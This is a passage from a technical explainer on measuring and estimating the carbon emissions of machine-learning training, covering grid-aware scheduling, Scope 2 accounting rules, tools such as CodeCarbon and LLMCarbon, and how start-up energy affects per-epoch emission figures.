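A larger percentage saving can avoid fewer emissions if the job uses little electricity. At 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, saving 27.1 per cent of the image classifier's 0.04 kilowatt-hours avoids about 5 grams of emissions, while saving 2.5 per cent of the large model's 13,812 kilowatt-hours avoids about 173 kilograms.

The savings from pausing are upper limits for long jobs. The simulation chose the cleanest hours from historical data, whereas WattTime's forecasts reached only 24 hours ahead. It also left out the overhead of pausing and restarting, although each restart repeats some start-up work.

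Idle power may be a bigger problem. The study counted only the energy the GPUs used for the job. If the 256 GPUs stayed reserved but idle during the eight extra days, at 50 watts each, they would use about 2,460 kilowatt-hours, or 18 per cent of the job's energy, in the hours when electricity is dirtiest. That would more than cancel the average saving of 11.4 per cent. Pausing makes sense if other people can use the hardware in the meantime, but their jobs would then run in the dirty hours, so total emissions fall only if some of the work can wait. Moving the job to a cleaner region avoids this problem, provided there is spare capacity.

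### Location-based and market-based accounting

Companies that train large models often report much lower emissions than the local grid's carbon intensity would imply, because they buy renewable energy certificates. A certificate is a tradable record that a generator produced one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. The buyer does not have to receive power from that generator.

GHG Protocol's current rules, published in 2015, require companies with such contracts to report two figures for Scope 2, the category for purchased energy. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines both figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions intensity of the grid where the company operates, and the market-based figure uses the electricity the company has chosen to buy.

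Suppose a company uses 100 megawatt-hours to train a model on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 40 tonnes. If it holds wind certificates for 75 megawatt-hours, those count as zero in the market-based figure. The other 25 megawatt-hours are multiplied by the intensity of the "residual mix", the electricity that nobody has claimed through a certificate or contract. If that intensity is 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, the market-based total is 12.5 tonnes. The residual mix is usually dirtier than the grid average because other buyers have already claimed much of the clean power. Using it prevents two companies from counting the same wind power.

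Supporters of the market-based method, including the Center for Resource Solutions (2025), which campaigns to keep it, argue that it reflects the choices suppliers and customers make when they buy and sell electricity. A company that pays extra for wind power gets no credit for it in a location-based figure, which removes one reason to pay.

A certificate may change who claims the clean power without changing how much fuel anyone burns. If a wind farm would have run anyway, selling its certificates to a datacentre does not switch off a gas plant. WattTime (2025) gives this concern as one reason for revising the rules. Dodge and colleagues argue that buying clean energy is not the same as using it, so decisions about where and when to train should depend on the state of the grid.

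In the full responses that GHG Protocol (2026) collected, some respondents valued the location-based method because it leaves out complicated contracts and treats companies on the same grid equally. Others objected that the result depends mostly on a company's location and hardly at all on its own efforts.

For a single training run, the location-based figure is more informative because the market-based figure reflects the company's purchasing more than its training. A company with enough certificates can report zero market-based emissions both for an efficient run and for one that uses ten times the energy.

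### The revision of the rules

GHG Protocol is revising the 2015 rules, and the main dispute is over how closely in time certificates must match electricity use. The current rules let a company match them over a whole year, so certificates from midday solar power can cover training at night. A proposal released for consultation in October 2025 would have required large organisations to match them hour by hour, with power that could plausibly reach the place where they use it.

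Suppose the company holds solar certificates for 40 kilowatt-hours to cover the four-epoch run, half generated during the first epoch and half during the second. With annual matching, the certificates cover the whole run, and its market-based emissions are zero. With hourly matching, only 10 kilowatt-hours count in each of the first two epochs, and the surplus cannot carry over. If the residual mix in the evening is 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the run's market-based emissions are then 8 kilograms, all from the last two epochs. The location-based total is 10 kilograms under either rule.

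Most of the nearly 1,100 responses were unenthusiastic. According to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*, 22 per cent of all respondents strongly favoured hourly matching, compared with only 12 per cent of businesses. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the responses, so the overall figure partly reflects who replied. Nonprofits and academics were about evenly divided.

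Opponents feared that mandatory hourly matching would discourage companies from buying clean energy and would be expensive to administer and audit. The law firm Linklaters points out that certificates could be scarce at night. Nine members of the Scope 2 Technical Working Group, the experts who draft the rules, proposed making hourly matching optional. Supporters answered that the scarcity is intended, because it would give companies a reason to pay for storage or for plants that run at night.

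In July 2026 the board that oversees the standard considered both views. The minutes, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), record a straw poll in which a supermajority favoured developing two market-based measures, each supporting different claims. The poll was not a final decision. GHG Protocol (2026) plans a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard, joint with the International Organization for Standardization, in the last quarter of 2028. Meanwhile it advises companies that want to go further to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting any of them from another.

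Some hourly reporting will come sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, but its new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their hourly use matches renewable generation (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Google already tracks its clean energy with hourly certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). Until the 2015 rules change, a company can use daytime solar certificates to report zero market-based emissions for a model it trained at night, as long as it also reports the location-based figure.

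## Calculators, trackers and estimates from compute

Several tools estimate a run's emissions from its power use, its duration and the carbon intensity of its electricity. A calculator uses details the researcher enters, while a tracker reads or estimates power during training. Other methods start from the amount of arithmetic training requires, so they are useful for runs that nobody monitored or that have not started.

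### The ML CO2 Impact calculator

Lacoste, Luccioni and Schmidt released *Machine Learning's CO2 Impact*, a web calculator better known as ML CO2 Impact, in 2019. The user enters a type of GPU, the hours of use, and the cloud provider and region. The calculator looks up the chip's rated power and the region's carbon intensity, then multiplies:

emissions = rated power × hours × carbon intensity

The 30-kilogram figure for the legal reward models comes from the same multiplication.

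ML CO2 Impact also generates a paragraph that researchers can paste into their papers. The paragraph lists the hours, hardware, rated power, region, emissions and the percentage of emissions that the provider offset. Readers can then redo the calculation with better numbers, provided the hours are GPU-hours. If the researcher entered clock hours for a job on eight GPUs, the result is one-eighth of the correct figure.

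The calculator has no input for the number of epochs, so to estimate one epoch the user has to time it and enter that duration. The calculator uses the same power for every hour. Its data may also be out of date. The developers describe the project as "passively maintained", with no active updates to the data or code, so users may need to look up recent GPUs and current carbon intensities themselves.

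### What CodeCarbon measures and what it assumes

CodeCarbon is a free Python package that runs alongside the training program. The current version, CodeCarbon (2026) 3.3.3, came out in November. By default it takes a reading every 15 seconds, adds up the energy used by the GPU, CPU and memory, and multiplies the total by a carbon intensity. How much of this is measurement depends on the machine, as CodeCarbon's *Methodology* explains:

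| Part | With a suitable sensor | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Energy counter, or power readings once a second | Not counted |
| CPU | Energy counter | Rated power, adjusted for load |
| Memory | Measured on a few machines only | About 5 watts per memory module |
| Disks, network, cooling, other equipment | Not counted | Not counted |

On Linux, the CPU reading comes from a set of energy counters called RAPL. CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that only administrators can read these by default, and that most containers and virtual machines do not have them at all. CodeCarbon then normally estimates CPU power from how busy the processor is:

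CPU power = rated power × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

When CodeCarbon estimates a CPU's power from its load, measured from 0 to 1, it uses a cubic curve. A 360-watt CPU at half load would count as 76.5 watts. CodeCarbon can also try to count only the training program's share of the CPU, and in that mode it uses a straight line. A program that kept half of the same CPU's cores busy would count as 180 watts. According to the documentation, neither formula has a source.

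On the machines the developers tested, the CPU estimate was between 60 per cent too low and 190 per cent too high. The error in a training run's total is smaller if the GPU uses most of the energy. For example, if the GPU draws 300 watts and the CPU actually draws 60, an estimate 190 per cent too high puts the CPU at 174 watts and raises the total by 32 per cent. An estimate 60 per cent too low reduces the total by 10 per cent.

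A missing GPU sensor is much more serious, because CodeCarbon then counts the GPU's energy as zero. If the run shares a GPU with other programs, CodeCarbon overestimates the run's energy, because it attributes all of the GPU's energy to the run, even in the mode that separates out the program's share of the CPU.

CodeCarbon uses a PUE of 1.0 by default, which leaves out cooling and other datacentre overhead. If the user sets a different PUE, CodeCarbon includes it in the energy figure for every component. Multiplying those figures by PUE again would count the overhead twice.

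The carbon intensity may be a guess too. CodeCarbon uses the user's own figure if there is one. Otherwise, it looks for data on the cloud region, the live grid, the state or province, and the country. If it finds none, it uses a world average of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that intensity, the longest medical fine-tuning run in *Tug of Watts* would have emitted 1.31 kilograms, compared with 0.14 at the round figure for France. The results file does not record which source CodeCarbon used.

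The sources also count different emissions. CodeCarbon's country figures include emissions from the whole life cycle of electricity generation, but its figures for Chinese provinces include only direct carbon dioxide. A comparison between a run in Yunnan and one in Germany would therefore make Yunnan's emissions look slightly too low relative to Germany's. Entering the carbon intensity by hand avoids both problems.

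### Recording start-up and epochs separately

CodeCarbon can record parts of a run as separate tasks. Its *Tracking with Python* demonstrates this with loading a dataset and building a model. To separate start-up from training, a researcher can create the tracker at the top of the script, open a task called "start-up" before the program loads anything, and end it just before the first training step. Each epoch gets its own task, and so does any work after the last epoch, such as saving the model. The script has to save the result as each task ends, because CodeCarbon does not write tasks to disk by default.

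Carbontracker has commands for marking the start and end of each epoch, and can use early epochs to predict the rest of the run.

A tracker's total depends on when the tracker starts. The example script in CodeCarbon's *Track Carbon Emissions with HuggingFace Transformers* fine-tunes a small language model for three epochs, but starts the tracker only after loading the model and preparing the data. The result is one total for three epochs that leaves out most of the start-up emissions. Someone who ran this script with different numbers of epochs might find that the average per epoch hardly changed, and wrongly conclude that starting a run produces almost no emissions.

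Short epochs are also hard to separate when readings are 15 seconds apart. If three identical epochs last 20 seconds each, with readings at 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds, the first two epochs contain one reading each and the third contains two. A researcher who assigns each reading to the epoch in which it arrives will get the correct total, but the third epoch will appear to use twice as much energy as each of the others.

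Counting 15 seconds of energy use on the wrong side of an epoch boundary changes the result for an hour-long epoch by about 0.4 per cent. For shorter epochs, the researcher can record each one as a task, shorten the interval between readings, or measure ten epochs together and divide by ten. Very short intervals can distort the power figures, because CodeCarbon calculates average power by dividing energy by time, and a tiny error in the time between two readings can produce a figure in the millions of watts. In such cases, the energy figures are more reliable.

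### Tests against external meters

In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) compared CodeCarbon and the calculator's method with a plug-in energy meter. The meter sat between the wall socket and a workstation with one NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU, and a camera photographed its display at the start and end of each test. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, and averaged three runs of each test.

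CodeCarbon's energy figures were consistently 20 to 30 per cent too low. The calculator's method, which assumes a fixed 300 watts for the GPU, gave figures from 40 per cent too low to 40 per cent too high. It overestimated the energy use of small models, which left the GPU partly idle, and underestimated that of large ones. The most demanding model drew 534 watts at the wall. Assuming a different power rating would change the balance between over- and underestimates.

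If CodeCarbon is 20 to 30 per cent low, the true energy is 1.25 to 1.43 times its reading. That correction is reasonable for a similar workstation, but it may not hold for an eight-GPU server, or for training, because Fischer tested only models that had already been trained. Fischer used version 3.0.1, from May 2025. Later versions may estimate CPU and memory energy better, but they still leave out the fans and power supply losses.

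*Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compares CodeCarbon with an external meter during training and also finds that it reports too little energy. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues compared several trackers with meters during training on three machines in 2023. CodeCarbon reported 80 to 102 per cent of the metered energy and Carbontracker 64 to 85 per cent. The 102 per cent is doubtful because the meter took only one reading during that experiment. Eco2AI reported 50 to 68 per cent, but it is designed to count only the program's own energy, so comparing it with a meter on the whole machine is not a fair test.

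Comparisons of this kind go back at least to Bannour, Ghannay and colleagues (2021), who ran six tools on the same language-processing task.

A tracker that always reads 25 per cent low can still be used to rank two runs on the same machine correctly. Comparing a tracker's figure from one paper with a calculator's figure from another is much riskier, because Fischer's results show the two methods can err in opposite directions.

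### From arithmetic to emissions

Compute-based estimates begin with the number of floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. For a language model with P parameters trained on D tokens, the usual approximation is:

operations = 6 × P × D

Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each weight should change takes about four more. A second epoch over the same data doubles D, the number of tokens processed, and so doubles the number of operations.

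*LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) is a tool for estimating a model's emissions before anyone trains it. It divides the number of operations by the speed of the hardware to get the training time. The speed is the chip's peak speed multiplied by its efficiency, the proportion of that peak it achieves in practice. LLMCarbon predicts the efficiency from the size of the model and how the work is split among the chips. It then multiplies the training time by power, PUE and carbon intensity, and adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware.

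The calculation below applies these steps to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training used 10,000 V100 GPUs, each running at 19.7 per cent of its peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The calculation assumes 300 watts per GPU and a PUE of 1.1, and leaves out the power used by the rest of the server.

- Operations: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³
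- Time: 3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (10,000 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.197) = 1.28 million seconds, or 355 hours
- GPU energy: 10,000 × 0.30 kW × 355 h = about 1,070 MWh
- Datacentre energy: 1,070 MWh × 1.1 = about 1,170 MWh
- Emissions: 1,170 MWh × 0.429 t/MWh = about 500 tonnes

This is 9 per cent below the published 552 tonnes, but the efficiency figure comes from the same 2021 paper as the 552 tonnes, and someone estimating in advance would have had to guess it. Faiz and colleagues put the best achievable efficiency for a model like GPT-3 at 47 per cent, on about 1,500 GPUs. With that figure, the same steps give about 210 tonnes. The real difference would be smaller, because busier GPUs draw more power, but a wrong guess about efficiency can still outweigh most other errors.

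LLMCarbon's estimates were within 8.2 per cent of emissions figures Google published for large language models. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only a few models.

Faiz and colleagues criticise ML CO2 Impact for ignoring the number of parameters and for being unsuitable for large language models. The objection is fair when someone is planning a run and does not know how long it will take. Once the GPU-hours are known, model size matters much less, because the hours already reflect it.

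Faiz, Jiang and Chen acknowledge in *End-To-End Carbon Footprint Assessment and Modeling of Deep Learning* that LLMCarbon's time estimates do not account for how the hardware performs while loading the model's weights and doing preliminary computations. This omission matters more for short runs. Without a separate start-up term, estimated operating emissions rise in direct proportion to the number of epochs, so the average per epoch stays the same. LLMCarbon therefore cannot be used to test whether longer runs have lower average emissions per epoch.

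### Hugging Carbon's estimate for 5,227 models

*Hugging Carbon* applies compute-based estimation to models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. It covers the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads as of August 2025 and puts their combined training emissions at about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. The main formula is:

emissions = operations × (GPU power ÷ GPU speed) × PUE × time factor × carbon intensity

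The number of GPUs does not appear in the formula because doubling it doubles the power but halves the time. GPU utilisation also cancels out, which is harder to justify. This assumes that a GPU working at half speed draws half the power, but the A100 that Enskat and Wiesner tested drew 189 watts even when doing very little arithmetic. The detailed procedure in the paper's appendix is more realistic. It gives each type of GPU an average power and an efficiency, such as 400 watts and 35 per cent for an A100, and adds 20 per cent for other computing equipment, plus fixed amounts for each server and its network.

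The time factor is at least 1 and covers restarts, debugging, warm-up and communication delays. A factor of 1.1 adds 10 per cent to the running time. Because the factor multiplies the running time, the estimated start-up time grows with the length of the run, even though loading a model takes about as long before one epoch as before ten.

The paper defines AI training carbon intensity as emissions divided by the number of operations. It averages 0.14 tonnes per unit of compute for foundation and stand-alone models and 0.23 for fine-tuned ones. The paper labels the unit an EFLOP, which normally means 10¹⁸ operations, but this cannot be right. Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so at 0.14 tonnes per 10¹⁸ it would have emitted 5 million tonnes. With a unit of 10²¹, the result is about 5,000 tonnes, reasonably close to the paper's own estimate of 8,176.

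The measure is useful for comparing hardware. Models trained on the H100 and its close relatives had about 56 per cent lower emissions than those trained on the A100 family, after accounting for compute and the grid.

In the same statistical analysis, doubling the compute was associated with only about 78 per cent more emissions. This figure comes from comparing different models, and organisations that train large models tend to have more efficient datacentres. It does not show how emissions change as one run continues, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of doubling the number of epochs.

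Fine-tuning with LoRA needs a different compute estimate because most weights stay frozen. *Hugging Carbon* counts each frozen weight in a language model as 20 to 50 per cent of a trainable one. The lower end looks too small, because the forward pass alone takes two of the usual six operations per weight per token, or 33 per cent, and training must also pass gradients back through the frozen layers.

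### How missing data affects the estimate

Few developers publish the inputs to the formula. They give the GPU type for 955 of the 5,227 models, the training time for 179, the region for 54 and the electricity used for only 15. The researchers therefore sorted the models into three tiers. For Tier 1, details such as hardware and GPU-hours are available. For Tier 2, the number of operations is known or can be worked out, but the hardware and running time are missing. For Tier 3, at most the parameter count is available.

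The table shows how much each tier contributes to the uncertainty, using the paper's shares of emissions and its typical error for each tier.

| Tier | Share of emissions | Emissions | Typical error | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 19,800 t | 10% | 2,000 t |
| 2 | 60% | 36,000 t | 55% | 19,800 t |
| 3 | 7% | 4,200 t | 120% | 5,000 t |

The effects add up to about 27,000 tonnes, or 45 per cent, which the paper rounds down to 40 per cent. Adding them assumes that all the errors go in the same direction. Mistakes about individual models would partly cancel out, but the researchers also used a PUE of 1.2 throughout and treated all unidentified GPUs as A100s. If either assumption is wrong, it skews thousands of estimates in the same direction.

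Tier 3 includes almost half of the model pages that the researchers started with, before they removed duplicates, but it hardly affects the total, which depends mainly on Tier 2. The total would fall to 42,000 tonnes if Tier 2 models emitted half as much as estimated, and rise to 96,000 tonnes if they emitted twice as much. The higher figure is well above the stated range.

To test the method, the researchers hid some of the data for Tier 1 models and estimated their emissions again. With only Tier 2 information, half of the 312 estimates were wrong by more than 57 per cent and a tenth by more than 120 per cent. With only Tier 3 information, half of the 123 estimates were wrong by more than 99 per cent. The paper calls the Tier 2 results "highly stable", which is generous, since a tenth of them were more than 2.2 times the true figure. This measure also makes large underestimates look less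 serious than they are, since an estimate ten times too low has an error of only 90 per cent. The errors could be larger for real Tier 2 and Tier 3 models, because the researchers calibrated the method on Tier 1.

They also compared their estimates with emissions that developers had published for 292 models, after discarding 46 other published figures as unreliable or implausible. One of the discarded figures was 0.04 grams, which corresponds to about a second of GPU use. After they removed the most extreme errors, 74 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figures.

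An estimate can match a published figure and still be inaccurate. *Hugging Carbon* estimates 25 tonnes for BLOOM, close to the published 24.7, but its estimate includes PUE and the published figure does not. With PUE, BLOOM's emissions are about 30 tonnes. For its early Llama models, Meta assumed that GPUs drew their full rated power, so matching its figures mostly shows that the two estimates share similar assumptions.

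The 60,000 tonnes is a rough estimate for popular open models, and the actual figure is probably in the tens of thousands of tonnes. The estimate is too uncertain to rank individual models unless their emissions differ by much more than a factor of two.

### One epoch or a whole run

The methods also differ in how they treat start-up. Suppose start-up uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours and each epoch uses 0.5. The table shows what each method would report if its figures for power and speed were exactly right.

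| Method | Run of 1 epoch | Run of 4 epochs | Average over 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, given the full running time | 0.70 kWh | 2.20 kWh | 0.55 kWh |
| Tracker, started before loading | 0.70 kWh | 2.20 kWh | 0.55 kWh |
| Compute, no time factor | 0.50 kWh | 2.00 kWh | 0.50 kWh |
| Compute, time factor of 1.1 | 0.55 kWh | 2.20 kWh | 0.55 kWh |

Only the tracker can show directly that start-up used 0.2 kilowatt-hours and each epoch 0.5. A calculator can separate the two if the researcher has timed each part and knows its average power. The compute-based estimate with a time factor gets the four-epoch total right but puts a one-epoch run, including start-up, at 0.55 kilowatt-hours instead of 0.70.

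A tracker's split of emissions between start-up and training can still be slightly wrong. CodeCarbon leaves out fans and other equipment, which account for a larger share of a machine's power when the GPU is idle. If the GPU is mostly idle during start-up, CodeCarbon will probably underestimate emissions from start-up by a larger percentage than those from the epochs.

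## Added, average and total emissions as epochs accumulate

Let F be the energy a run uses at start-up, before its first training step, for work such as loading the model. Let e be the energy that each epoch adds. After n epochs:

total energy = F + ne

average energy per epoch = e + F/n

The emissions from start-up or from an epoch equal the energy it uses multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity. If start-up uses 0.06 kilowatt-hours, each epoch uses 0.04 kilowatt-hours and the grid emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, start-up emits 24 grams and each epoch adds 16 grams.

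| Epochs | Total energy | Total emissions | Average per epoch | Added by the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 kWh | 40 g | 40 g | 16 g |
| 3 | 0.18 kWh | 72 g | 24 g | 16 g |
| 10 | 0.46 kWh | 184 g | 18.4 g | 16 g |

The tenth epoch emits as much as the first. The average falls only because the 24 grams from start-up are divided among more epochs. Start-up adds 24 grams to the average of a one-epoch run, 8 grams with three epochs and 2.4 grams with ten. The average approaches the 16 grams that each epoch emits, but never reaches it.

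How quickly the average falls towards the added emissions depends on the ratio of F to e. Here start-up uses as much energy as 1.5 epochs, so the average is 150 per cent above the added emissions after one epoch, 15 per cent above after ten and 5 per cent above after thirty. If start-up used only a hundredth of an epoch's energy, the average would look constant from the first epoch.

Someone deciding whether to train for an eleventh epoch should use the 16 grams it would add, not the 18.4-gram average of the first ten. The average from a shorter run overestimates added emissions by more. After one epoch, the average is 40 grams, and multiplying that by ten gives 400 grams, more than twice the 184 grams that ten epochs emit.

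### When epochs differ

Real epochs are not identical, so the general formula adds them up one by one:

total energy = F + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

A new epoch lowers the average if it emits less than the average so far, and raises it if it emits more. After three epochs in the example, the average is 24 grams. A fourth epoch of 20 grams would lower it to 23, and one of 30 grams would raise it to 25.5. The average falls with the 20-gram epoch even though that epoch emits more than any of the three before it. A falling average is therefore not evidence that emissions per epoch are falling, and they may even be rising.

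Power traces show the two parts of the formula directly. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power about ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs. Each run begins with a start-up phase, in which power holds steady at one level and then at another. The run then repeats a pattern of training steps and checkpoints.

The energy of a single step also has a fixed part. For one set-up, fine-tuning on H200 GPUs with a memory-saving version of LoRA, the researchers fitted this relation:

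energy per step in joules = 2,176 + 4.52 × trillions of operations

The fit explains 99 per cent of the variation between steps. A step with 1,000 trillion operations would use about 6,700 joules, a third of it fixed. Combining two such steps into one would use about 11,200 joules instead of 13,400, or 16 per cent less. Larger batches can therefore lower e by reducing the number of steps per epoch, but they also change how the model learns.

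### Why a total can look flat

A run's true total emissions cannot fall as it continues. Every epoch uses energy because the hardware draws power throughout, so it adds emissions if the carbon intensity of the electricity is above zero.

A longer run can emit less than a separate, shorter one if it uses cleaner electricity or more efficient hardware. The 200-layer speaker verification network did so because its electricity was cleaner. Even then, neither run's total falls at any point.

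A total can still look flat, for example if start-up uses far more energy than the epochs. If start-up uses 2 kilowatt-hours and each epoch uses 0.01, the total is 2.01 after one epoch and 2.05 after five. Few trackers could reliably detect that 2 per cent rise, but the average falls by almost 80 per cent, from 2.01 to 0.41 kilowatt-hours per epoch.

A logarithmic graph can also make the increase hard to see. Equal distances on its axis represent equal multiples, which lets a 26-gram run and a 552-tonne run fit on the same graph. But on an axis from 1 gram to 1 tonne, the rise from 40 to 184 grams takes up only 11 per cent of the height.

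When total emissions are plotted against the maximum number of epochs allowed instead of the number completed, early stopping makes the line flat. Anthony and colleagues set a limit of 200 epochs for one of their medical networks, but its two runs stopped after 90 and 97 epochs. A limit of 100 or 400 would have produced much the same total, so the flat line doesn't show how much an extra epoch emits.

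The measurements may also be too coarse. When Bouza Heguerte and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, five epochs took about a minute, and on two machines the external meter recorded only one reading in that time. Rounding can also hide differences, since runs of 0.06 and 0.14 kilowatt-hours both appear as 0.1 when rounded to one decimal place.

### Ten times as many steps, six to eight times the energy

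The federated learning experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large fixed emissions can be. They fine-tuned two small language models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, to detect anomalies in computer logs. Each participant's turn lasted either 10 or 100 steps, so a whole run had either 2,500 or 25,000 steps.

Let F now be the fixed energy per participant's turn, e the energy per step and r the ratio between the long and short runs' energy:

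(F + 100e) / (F + 10e) = r

F/e = (100 − 10r) / (r − 1)

The fixed energy equals the energy of 8 steps if r is 6, the low end of the measured range, and of about 3 steps if r is 8, the high end. It would then account for 22 to 44 per cent of the energy in the short runs but only 3 to 7 per cent in the long ones.

Much of this "fixed" energy may not be start-up energy. Loading the model is a start-up cost, but selecting participants, combining their updates and saving checkpoints recur in every round. A fuller formula is:

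total = start-up + rounds × (energy per round + 5 × steps × energy per step)

The energy for combining and saving is proportional to the number of rounds and does not depend on the number of steps. Every run had 50 rounds, so the data are not enough to separate start-up energy from the energy per round. A real federation would also use energy to send updates between computers, which the simulation did not measure.

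It is also unclear whether a straight line is the right model, because the researchers tested only two step counts and a straight line fits any two points. Measuring a third, such as 50 steps, would have tested whether the line holds.

The difference between the two model sizes provides a weak check. On the A40 GPU, the larger model used 0.24 kilowatt-hours more than the smaller one with 10 steps and 2.22 more with 100. On the RTX 6000 Ada, the differences were 0.35 and 2.23. Applying the linear formula to these gaps gives:

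| GPU | Extra energy for each step per turn | Extra fixed energy |
|---|---|---|
| A40 | 0.022 kWh | 0.02 kWh |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 0.021 kWh | 0.14 kWh |

The figures per step agree well, but the fixed energy differs sevenfold, and there is no obvious reason why the same larger model would need so much more of it on one card. The RTX card's power readings also followed an odd pattern, which may reflect variation between runs, according to the paper, and each setting was run only once. The estimate of three to eight steps is therefore accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

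### Predicting a run from its first epoch

Carbontracker predicts a run's energy use by measuring one epoch (the default) and multiplying by the planned number of epochs. Anthony and colleagues tested these predictions in 2020 on two types of network and three sets of medical images. The predictions were off by 4.9 to 19.1 per cent for energy but only 0.8 to 4.6 per cent for duration. Since the durations were nearly right, most of the energy error must have come from power draw.

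The paper prints the log of one 100-epoch run:

| | Predicted after one epoch | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 h 54 min 54 s | 1 h 55 min 55 s |
| Energy | 1.160 kWh | 1.334 kWh |
| Average power, calculated from these | 606 W | 691 W |

Power in the first epoch was about 12 per cent below the average for the run, while the epoch's duration was within 1 per cent of typical. Both power figures include datacentre overhead, which does not affect their ratio.

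If the first epoch had included a lot of one-off start-up work, multiplying its figure by 100 would have given too high a total instead. Carbontracker starts counting when the script marks the beginning of the first epoch, so it normally leaves out earlier work such as loading the model. The paper notes that the first epoch was often shorter and used less energy than later ones, but does not explain why.

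An epoch in this run lasted about 70 seconds, and Carbontracker takes a reading roughly every ten seconds, so one reading near idle power, before the GPU was fully busy, could have lowered the epoch's average by around a tenth. The hardware may also have taken a while to reach its usual power.

There is better evidence for slow settling in del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment*. They trained image classifiers on three types of machine and found that epoch duration was stable, but that power took ten epochs to settle in 90 per cent of runs. They therefore count the unsettled epochs as measured and scale up only a sample of the later ones:

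total = energy of unsettled epochs + energy of sample × (settled epochs / epochs in sample)

Suppose the first ten epochs of a 100-epoch run use 0.40 kilowatt-hours and the next five use 0.25. The estimate for the full run is 0.40 + 0.25 × 90/5, or 4.9 kilowatt-hours. Scaling up the first ten epochs alone would give 4.0.

On held-out test runs, this method had a typical error of 7.2 kilojoules, compared with 159 kilojoules for the method used by ML CO2 Impact. It works well for long runs but is not useful for a three-epoch fine-tuning job. Ten epochs is also unlikely to be a general rule, since an epoch can last seconds or weeks.

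Bouza Heguerte and colleagues, by contrast, found constant energy per epoch. Their machine may explain the difference. It had eight mostly idle GPUs and used 280 watt-hours over ten epochs, compared with 204 when left idle for the same time. Idle power accounted for nearly three-quarters of the energy, so small changes in GPU power would hardly affect the total. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) also reports roughly constant power during language-model training when averaged over each minute.

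*Computing Within Limits* (2024) suggests measuring a single epoch and extrapolating, because energy rises in proportion to time. This works well for predicting duration, but for energy the Carbontracker results suggest allowing for an error of up to 20 per cent or also measuring a few later epochs.

### Per-epoch figures in machine translation

Yusuf, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Curb Your Carbon Emissions*, trained translation networks on about 30,000 sentences in English, French and German. They trained each network for ten epochs and also, in separate runs, only until it reached a set translation score. Dividing their totals by the number of epochs gives these averages for one of the two types of network:

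| Translation | Epochs in short run | Average, short run | Average, ten-epoch run |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 4 | 3.64 g | 6.43 g |
| English to French | 2 | 3.63 g | 4.73 g |
| German to English | 2 | 3.56 g | 5.27 g |
| German to French | 4 | 3.49 g | 3.64 g |
| French to German | 8 | 3.56 g | 4.21 g |
| French to English | 2 | 3.52 g | 3.47 g |

Total emissions from the short runs fit a straight line very closely. Each epoch adds about 3.55 grams, and start-up accounts for less than 0.1 grams. Either start-up used very little energy or the tracker began after start-up had finished, and the paper does not specify which.

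The ten-epoch runs do not fit the line. The ten-epoch English-to-German run emitted 77 per cent more per epoch than the four-epoch run. Start-up emissions cannot explain this, because spreading them over more epochs would lower the average. Location is a more likely explanation. The researchers used Google Colab, a cloud service that does not let users choose the datacentre, so separate sessions may have used electricity with different carbon intensities. The paper reports emissions but not energy use, so readers cannot check this explanation.

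Results for the second type of network show that such data can be misleading. Comparing the short and ten-epoch runs gives start-up emissions of about 3 grams for German to French and slightly below zero for English to French. Start-up emissions cannot be negative, and the two tasks used the same type of GPU and datasets of the same size, so the differences probably come from the conditions of each run.

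### An extrapolation to 1,000 epochs

Liu and Yin (2024), in *Green AI*, fine-tuned the language model BERT for three epochs and recorded emissions of 11.5 grams. From this they estimated that 1,000 epochs would emit 3.83 kilograms:

11.5 g × 1,000 / 3 = 3,833 g

The calculation assumes that start-up emitted nothing. If start-up accounted for 20 per cent of the original 11.5 grams, it would have emitted 2.3 grams, and each epoch would have emitted 3.07 grams. The total for 1,000 epochs would then be about 3.07 kilograms, so the published estimate would be 25 per cent too high. If the tracker started after loading, the estimate would be too low, but only by the few grams emitted during start-up.

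Start-up is a minor problem with this estimate. Liu and Yin present it as an estimate for companies training large language models, but measuring an epoch of fine-tuning BERT on a set of reading questions is almost no help in estimating those companies' emissions. Fine-tuning BERT for 1,000 epochs would also be very unusual.

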